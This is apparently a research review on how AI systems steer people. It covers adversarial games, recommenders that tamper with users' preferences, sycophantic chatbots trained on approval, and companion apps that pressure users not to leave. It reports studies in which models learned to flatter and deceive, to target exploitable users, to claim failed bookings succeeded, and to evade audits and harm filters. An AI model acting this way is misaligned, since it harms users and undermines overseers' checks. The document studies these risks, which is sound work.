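Later experiments gave AI systems some of these further means. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI member of a human team used reinforcement learning to work out when to sabotage the team, based on the team's record of right and wrong answers. It lowered the team's score. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. An agent given only a hidden aim shifted people's preferences about as well as one that was also given a set of psychological tactics. This fits the two-button result, in which a program given only an objective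 developed its own tactics.

If a network of ten units can support this much steering, the method does not need AGI. More capable AI would help mainly by predicting behaviour better, since an adversary can exploit only the regularities that its model of people captures. Larger models of human choice, such as Centaur, could in principle predict behaviour in games and conversations that a tiny network cannot represent. Dezfouli and colleagues also describe how researchers could improve a predictor by repeatedly testing designs on people and retraining it on the results.

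However intelligent the adversary in the two-button game was, it could not steer someone who pressed at random and ignored the faces. That person would choose the target half the time whatever the schedule. People can be steered this way because they learn from results, and if they stopped doing so they would do worse at almost everything else.

### Detecting the steering from behaviour

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies how such adversaries change people's behaviour in the two-button and response-inhibition games. It uses networks of only four units, following a method from *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025). With so few units, researchers can plot how a player's preference changes after each kind of event.

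The method expresses a preference as log odds, *L* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of pressing each button. Zero means indifference. If the same event kept happening, such as an unrewarded press of the first button, the preference would settle at a fixed point, *L*\*. George and colleagues found that the fixed point for unrewarded presses moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary, which raises the chance of pressing that button from 44 to 75 per cent. A run of unrewarded presses normally leaves people slightly against a button, but under the adversary they kept favouring it.

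The work's two published abstracts differ on how far the change extends. One describes a reshaping of people's entire decision dynamics. The other, also by George and colleagues, reports that in the two-button game, responses to missing rewards changed significantly but responses to rewards did not. This narrower description is safer because it includes a test of both responses. Even so, the adversary shows the network an unusual set of situations, so the fitted values could shift without any change in how people learn.

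George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point beforehand predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation between people. By coincidence, 36 per cent of players resisted, and these players had been nearly indifferent between the buttons at the start. If susceptibility means the change from the starting value, part of the correlation arises automatically, because people who start low have further to rise. If there is also a real link, a regulator could use it to protect the most susceptible people, and a manipulator could use it to target them.

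The proposed audit fits a tiny network to the log of each user's behaviour, finds the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose fixed point falls outside the normal range. This needs a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues found that tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to outperform simpler models, although learning from many subjects at once cut this from 3,000 to 350 in one task with mice. A full session of the two-button game yields only 100 choices. A popular app records far more, but its users rarely face two fixed options with a clear reward.

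The normal range is also hard to establish. If an app steers all its users, there may be no unsteered group to compare them with, and a user's behaviour can also drift for innocent reasons, such as a product getting better. A capable adversary could also evade the audit. Its developer could reduce its reward during training whenever a simulated player's fixed point left the normal range, which would favour tactics that the audit misses. Auditing would be one safeguard among several, and it would be harder to evade if the auditor could also see what the system had offered and when. In the two-button game, that record would show the other button's rewards repeatedly falling on turns when the player was about to press the target.

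## Recommender systems that shape what they predict

A recommender system predicts what a user will click on or watch and shows the items with the highest scores. Unlike the program that steered players in the two-button game, it usually has no fixed target. But what it shows affects what the user does next, so the system partly causes the behaviour it predicts, and it can become more accurate by changing the user.

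Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a widely published economic forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. The same happens when a traffic service predicts a clear road and drivers fill it. A video recommender's prediction, by contrast, becomes more likely to come true, because displaying a video prominently makes people more likely to watch it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a more harmful case, in which a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default.

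### Learning and steering

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the people it describes. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption. Let *θ* stand for a model, *D*(*θ*) for how people behave once a firm has put that model into use, and Risk(*θ*, *D*) for the model's average error on behaviour *D*. The error the firm sees after launch is the performative risk:

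PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

If *φ* is the firm's current model, *D*(*φ*) describes people as they are now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk into two parts:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first term is the model's error on people as they are, and reducing it is called learning. The term in square brackets is the change in error that the model causes by altering people's behaviour, and reducing it is called steering. The equation is true by arithmetic, since the added term cancels, but it separates two ways a firm's results can improve.

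Suppose a news feed always predicts that users will choose politics. At first it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Its recommendations then shift users' tastes until it is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, so its performative risk is 0.40 + (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.10. A second feed learns each user's habits and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. It does not change users' tastes, so its performative risk is 0.20 + 0 = 0.20. The second feed made half as many errors about the original users, but a firm that compared errors after launch would keep the first.

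The square brackets cover any change in behaviour, whatever its cause. Users may have come to prefer politics, which would be a preference shift, or they may choose politics because the feed now offers little else. The error falls to 10 per cent in both cases, so a firm's accuracy figures cannot show whether users' tastes have changed.

A firm can also change its users' behaviour unintentionally by retraining its model on recent data. Suppose politics would make up 30 per cent of a user's reading if the feed predicted none, and every 10 percentage points in the feed's forecast add 5 points to the actual share. If the feed forecasts 30 per cent, the actual share is 45 per cent. After retraining, the feed forecasts 45 per cent, and the share rises to 52.5 per cent. With further retraining, the share settles at 60 per cent, where the forecast is correct.

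Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They compare it to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts it. The firm would see its forecasting error fall from 15 points to zero and could easily conclude that it had discovered what the user liked. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if behaviour responds weakly enough to the model and the error measure meets certain conditions. If every 10 points of forecast added 12 points of reading instead of 5, retraining would raise the share to 100 per cent.

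### Performative power

A firm gains from steering only if it can move its users. In *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), the term in the title means the largest average change in users' behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its system:

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))]

Here *U* is the set of users, and the sum covers every user *u*. *F* is the set of changes the firm could make, *z*(*u*) is what a user does now, and *z*_f(*u*) is what the same user would do after change *f*. The function dist measures the difference between these two behaviours, E averages over chance, and sup gives the largest effect that any change in *F* could have. If a new ranking would raise three users' daily political viewing by 15, 0 and 30 minutes, the average change is 15 minutes. If no other available change would have a larger average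 effect, the firm's performative power over political viewing is 15 minutes a day.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains almost nothing by steering its users rather than just learning from existing data. In their economic model, monopoly and personalisation increase this power, while competition reduces it. Two firms whose services are perfect substitutes can have none, because users would leave rather than adapt. Social networks are poor substitutes for one another because people who switch can't take their friends and followers with them. Competition therefore probably protects their users less.

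Under this definition, giving a firm new kinds of action can never reduce its performative power, because that power is the largest effect of any change available to the firm. If a firm's AI becomes able to write posts and hold conversations, the firm can still reorder other people's posts, so it has at least as much power as before.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured part of this power in online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the drop reached 66 per cent. These figures are lower limits on a search engine's power over clicks, because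 it can do more than swap results. They do not measure power over preferences, because someone who clicks on a different link may still want the same thing.

### User tampering in a simulation

A recommender could also learn to change people's preferences because doing so increases its later reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering and demonstrate it on five simulated users, with a strong and a moderate user on each side of politics and one centrist. Each user was modelled as three probabilities of clicking, one each for a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Each user received 30 recommendations from these sources.

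The recommender used Q-learning, the reward-seeking algorithm that had served as a simulated player in the two-button research. It earned a point for each click and nothing for accuracy. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in one way for recommendations to change users. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. This rule deliberately simplified research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

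The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed users centrist posts and posts from one side to find out their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed partisan users mostly opposing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them posts from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. It showed the centrist user, whom the built-in rule did not affect, mostly centrist posts throughout. The strategy also worked on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

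A small calculation shows how planning ahead can yield more clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies a user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by 1.2. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the chance of a click on that post is 10 per cent rather than 40. But it raises the chance for later left-wing posts from 40 to 48 per cent, so four of them recover the loss. A system that considers only the next click would show 30 left-wing posts, for an expected 12 clicks. A system that plans over the whole session could show four right-wing posts first, raising the chance to its 75 per cent limit, and then 26 left-wing ones, for an expected 0.4 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks.

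Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a much cruder strategy earned about as much reward. It recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. They take this as a sign that safer strategies can be just as rewarding. However, about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so this strategy would also accidentally polarise partisan users.

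The simulation shows that a planning system will change people if it has a way to do so and this helps it meet its objective. The researchers programmed how the simulated people respond, so the simulation cannot show that real people would respond the same way.

The incentive also exists outside simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders, and a chatbot that learns from user ratings can have a similar incentive. A firm can create the incentive even with short-sighted recommenders. If it tests several side by side and keeps the one with the most use after six months, it favours any that happen to change users in profitable ways. Designers could penalise a recommender for shifting preferences, but they would need to know how a user's tastes would have developed without it.

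### Experiments on social media feeds

In early large experiments during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw different political content, but the switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

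Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that such a test could miss an effect that had already happened, because switching an algorithm off may not reverse the changes it has made in people. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some users had started on each feed, so the team could study switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

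| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching on were all statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes, a small effect. Party loyalty and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) did not change.

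The accounts people followed help to explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, and users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those activists would still appear in their chronological feeds if they later switched back. Meta's null result is therefore compatible with the algorithm having already affected the same users, though it does not prove that it had.

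Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The results also come from only one platform at one time.

A second experiment on X changed the ranking itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

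An earlier version of the work, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports the effects on a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards the opposing party. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. The team equates each change with about three years of the historical trend in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that come within 0.2 points of zero. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

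Both experiments show that the choice of posts can change what people think or feel about politics, but not that X's system changed people in order to predict them better. The conservative shift could be a by-product of promoting popular posts, since posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. In the reranking experiment, the researchers chose the changes to the feed, and showing more or less hostility did not significantly affect how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. A system rewarded for engagement would therefore have gained little from showing more hostility, at least within a week.

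### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides closer evidence of how a deployed recommender responds to its users. For about a week in 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. The platform raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped once a user had been shown one clip.

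In a sample of 200,000 people, users assigned to the promotion spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app in those hours than the control group, although only 18 per cent of them received a clip. Their total use rose by 2.18 per cent. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Their feeds also had more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about cars and books.

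Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The promotion supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more of what those users already liked. On this account, the system learned these users' tastes rather than changing them. The changes in the feed support this explanation, because the categories that took up more of it tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing.

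Changed tastes or habits could still have contributed. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category, and either better recommendations or a growing habit of watching late at night would produce that pattern. The platform's logs record what people watched, not what they wanted, so they are not enough to fully separate the two explanations. People lost sleep under either one, so a recommender can do harm just by learning what users like, without changing their tastes or habits.

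### Whether a deployed system has steered people to predict them better

None of these field experiments shows a deployed system shifting people's preferences to make people easier to predict. To show this, researchers would need evidence that preferences had changed, that the change made people easier to predict, and that the system had learned to make those recommendations because they had this effect.

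Kasirzadeh and Evans's formal definition of tampering suggests a test for the last of these. Researchers would train the same recommender twice, once where its recommendations can affect users' later tastes and once where they cannot, and compare what it recommends. They can remove the effect on tastes in a simulation by changing a line of code, but they cannot remove it in real people. A platform could approximate the test by comparing a short-sighted recommender with one that plans ahead, and surveying users about their interests outside the app.

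Independent researchers can rarely run such a comparison. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that company policies and short observation periods limit experiments on real platforms, while simulations depend on their assumptions. A seven-week study would miss a shift in taste that took two years.

The lack of proof is also weak reassurance about more capable systems. To plan a change in someone's tastes, a recommender must predict how that person would respond to months of recommendations, and ordinary click records provide little clear evidence of this. Chiron could not make that prediction because it treats a person's records as a snapshot, but a successor that modelled how people change over time might.

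Training a recommender to optimise only for the next click would remove its incentive to plan such a change, however capable it was. This protection would fail if the firm then chose among recommenders by their long-term results. Even if the firm didn't do this, routine retraining could take a user from 30 per cent politics to 60 per cent.

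## Chatbots that advise people and are trained on their approval

A recommender can only choose among existing posts and videos, while a chatbot writes its own messages. People also ask chatbots what to do about their marriages, health and savings. More than 20 per cent of young American adults turn to chatbots for personal support, according to figures in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. If a developer trains a chatbot on how much users like its answers, the chatbot has the same kind of incentive as a feed that maximises clicks, but many more ways to act on it. One common result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear.

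### How approval becomes a training signal

A developer starts with a model that predicts text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

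Developers can measure what people like in two ways. They can pay people to compare answers, then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people would choose. They can also collect ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which costs almost nothing. Either way, people usually rate an answer moments after reading it. Someone who asks whether to confront their sister knows whether the reply was pleasant before they can find out whether confronting her was wise.

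Training can produce flattery without anyone intending it. If reassuring answers get slightly more approval than frank ones, training makes reassurance slightly more common, and each round adds to the effect. Training rewards approval whether or not an answer won it by giving good reasons, and on Klenk's account that kind of indifference is the mark of manipulation.

### Training on simulated users

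Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this process could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their test conversations. In each of four settings, the chatbot talked to users simulated by language models, who gave a thumbs up or down. The team trained the chatbot on those ratings, had the new version talk to more users, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

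| What the simulated user brings | What wins approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A strong desire to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| A request for a booking, which fails because of an error the user cannot see | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Uncertainty about trying something harmful for the first time | Advice that leads the user to try it and enjoy it | To omit the risks |
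| A political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues had designed the users to reward it, so the result shows that training can find and amplify such behaviour, but not how many real people would reward it. They concede that the third setting in particular is unrealistic.

Many real people would object if a chatbot acting as a therapist encouraged them to take drugs. The team therefore reran the experiment in the first setting with only a small share of exploitable users, whose background details hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background details did not describe the exploitable users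 as gullible.

An invented example shows how a chatbot can gain approval by targeting exploitable users. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 80 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 30 per cent of the time, while exploitable users approve of honest advice 30 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time. In 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with exploitable users, honest advice for everyone gets 7,840 + 60 = 7,900 approvals. Harmful encouragement for everyone gets 2,940 + 180 = 3,120. A chatbot that gives harmful encouragement to the exploitable users and honest advice to the rest gets 7,840 + 180 = 8,020. The developer would see approval rise from 79.0 to 80.2 per cent and could easily mistake this for a small improvement in the product.

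Paid raters offer some protection against this, because the model usually has no information about them and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But when users give the ratings, their messages reveal a great deal about them.

### Why some remedies backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem even without the remedy. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored no worse on these tests than the original.

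The team then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not flag this gentle discouragement, which still avoided a thumbs down, so training reinforced it. A better filter would catch the remark about the weather, but filtering works only while the filter can recognise manipulation better than the chatbot can disguise it.

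The researchers also let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, sometimes while planning to deceive them. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. It does suggest that someone checking a model's reasoning for signs of harm could find a sincere-sounding excuse instead.

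The same behaviours emerged in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The team could not make training work well over longer conversations of up to ten steps, so they did not find out what a chatbot would learn if it could plan that far ahead. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

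The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let

score = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × approval

and suppose a frank answer rates 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one rates 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* = 0.8, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With *w* = 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The answers and the users are the same in both cases, and only the weighting has changed.

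Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial could not provide an independent check.

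OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would penalise advice that people later regret. But a system that maximises satisfaction over months also has an incentive to change what satisfies people, as does a recommender that plans over a whole session.

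### What happens in real conversations

The GPT-4o episode lasted days, and OpenAI did not publish how many people it affected. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary use. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

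Severe cases of distorted belief, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion about being under surveillance, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 severe cases of potential distortion. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

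These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, then returned to say it had not sounded like them. Both percentages are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

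Users proposed ideas, the chatbot endorsed them, and the users built on the endorsements. This was far more common than the chatbot inventing falsehoods, which it seldom did. Training on approval would be expected to produce this pattern, but the study cannot show that it was the cause.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief also scored above average, while those in which users had acted against their values scored well below it. Users can therefore give a low rating for a harm they notice, such as a message they regret sending, but not for a false belief they still hold. Training on these ratings would reward the chatbot for encouraging such beliefs.

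The team tested whether a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would encourage disempowering answers or filter them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, and the preference model chose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the unselected answers, so it had neither effect.

### Effects on judgement

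*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The study also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

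The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Those whose conduct it endorsed felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, so labelling such advice is a poor safeguard.

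Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. In a single-conversation study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as the comparison and found that sycophancy did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both results can be right, but flattery alone may have a smaller effect than the first experiment implies.

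*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that flattery can mislead even a person who reasons well. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution the data *d* would have if the user's suspicion *h*\* were true, rather than from the real distribution. Suppose Irene, the pension customer, thinks her fund is equally likely to be risky or sound. She expects 80 per cent of the news about a risky fund to be bad, compared with 40 per cent for a sound one. She sounds worried, so the chatbot finds her a bad story. If she treats it as a random story, it doubles the odds she gives to the fund being risky, and three such stories raise her estimate of the probability from 50 to 89 per cent. This can happen even if every story is true and the fund is sound.

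She wrongly assumes that the chatbot would have found good news if there had been any. If she knew that it would give a worried customer bad news whatever the facts, she would learn nothing from the stories and would stay at 50 per cent.

### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) argue that users do make roughly this correction. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 types, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

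The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to drive them further apart. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. A version that the team had instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. The likely reason is that even slanted advice contained facts and counterarguments that people had not considered.

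The gain in accuracy is better evidence of benefit than the convergence in how much people shared with a stranger. People who value generosity differently ought to share different amounts, so a chatbot that moves them closer together is not clearly helping them. The decisions also differed from the ones that worry critics most. Choosing an investment rarely requires people to admit that they treated someone badly, and flattery may do more harm when the truth is painful. People who used AI less than weekly benefited less from the correction, which suggests that they had not learned how much to discount the chatbot's praise.

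### Effects on reliance

To test whether people come to rely on a chatbot over repeated conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group with no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

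These effects were small after three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The study was too short to show whether the effects grow with time. If they did, people would lose some of the frank opinions from friends that could correct a chatbot's flattery.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an extra-sycophantic version of a chatbot less than the standard one. Users may want a chatbot to flatter them only up to a point, and their approval would then not push developers beyond it.

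### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers ran 200 conversations with each app. In each one, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and classified the app's reply.

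Five of the apps used emotional pressure in an average of 37.4 per cent of their replies to a goodbye, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Their chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, pleaded loneliness, or described the character grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, never did this. On the three services that the team checked, between 12 and 23 per cent of conversations included a farewell. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations, so the pressure falls mainly on the most involved users.

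De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, to measure whether manipulative replies kept them talking. After a polite reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot instead hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity explained much of that effect. Other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back, and none worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. The team also read a sample of messages from people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, and three quarters of those people said again that they wanted to leave.

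The audit does not show whether anyone designed these replies. A company could have written instructions to keep users talking, trained the chatbot to prolong conversations, or started with a language model that imitates clingy characters from fiction. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and needy and coercive language had the largest effect. That could discourage companies from using the crudest tactics. The hint about one more thing to say kept people in the conversation longest and drew almost no complaints, so a system trained on both engagement and ratings would probably keep using it.

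### When deference serves a person

One could object that adults choose these chatbots freely, are entitled to take advice from whomever they like, and often get useful answers. The accuracy gains that Conlon and Schwardmann measured support the last point. People also defer to doctors and accountants, and someone who checked every prescription against the medical literature would be worse off. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself. They point out that a person who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no control over where they go.

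A person's choice is good evidence of benefit when they can tell how good the advice is. Most people discover quickly if a navigation system sends them the wrong way. They may never discover that a chatbot was wrong about their partner's motives, particularly if they left the partner because of what it told them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots made them feel understood, which is a real benefit but little evidence that the advice was good. Sharma and colleagues also cite two long-running trials that found no lasting benefit to wellbeing from sustained use of AI for personal matters.

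Whether people benefit from deferring to a chatbot depends largely on what its advice is based on. If Irene asks about her pension and the chatbot compares the charges, she gains from following it because the answer depends on facts she lacked. If it instead tells her that her instincts are sound, she is following her own first impression with more confidence. One can test for this by asking the same question twice, showing a preference for a different answer each time. The test works best on matters of fact, such as charges, where the answer should stay the same. An answer about how much risk she can bear may rightly change, since it depends on what she wants.

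Deference also weakens judgement when people lose the ability to notice bad advice or have nowhere else to take a problem. Some users in the Claude conversations dismissed friends and therapists as inadequate and asked what to do before almost every action. For someone in crisis, relying heavily on a chatbot may still be better than having no help. A chatbot that served such a person well would help them reach other people, but approval ratings and time spent in the app do little to reward that.

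### Whether newer models flatter less

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of better guidance about relationships, and reports that the model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject and also improved on others. According to company figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The figures describe use in spring 2026 and do not cover later models such as Opus 5.5.

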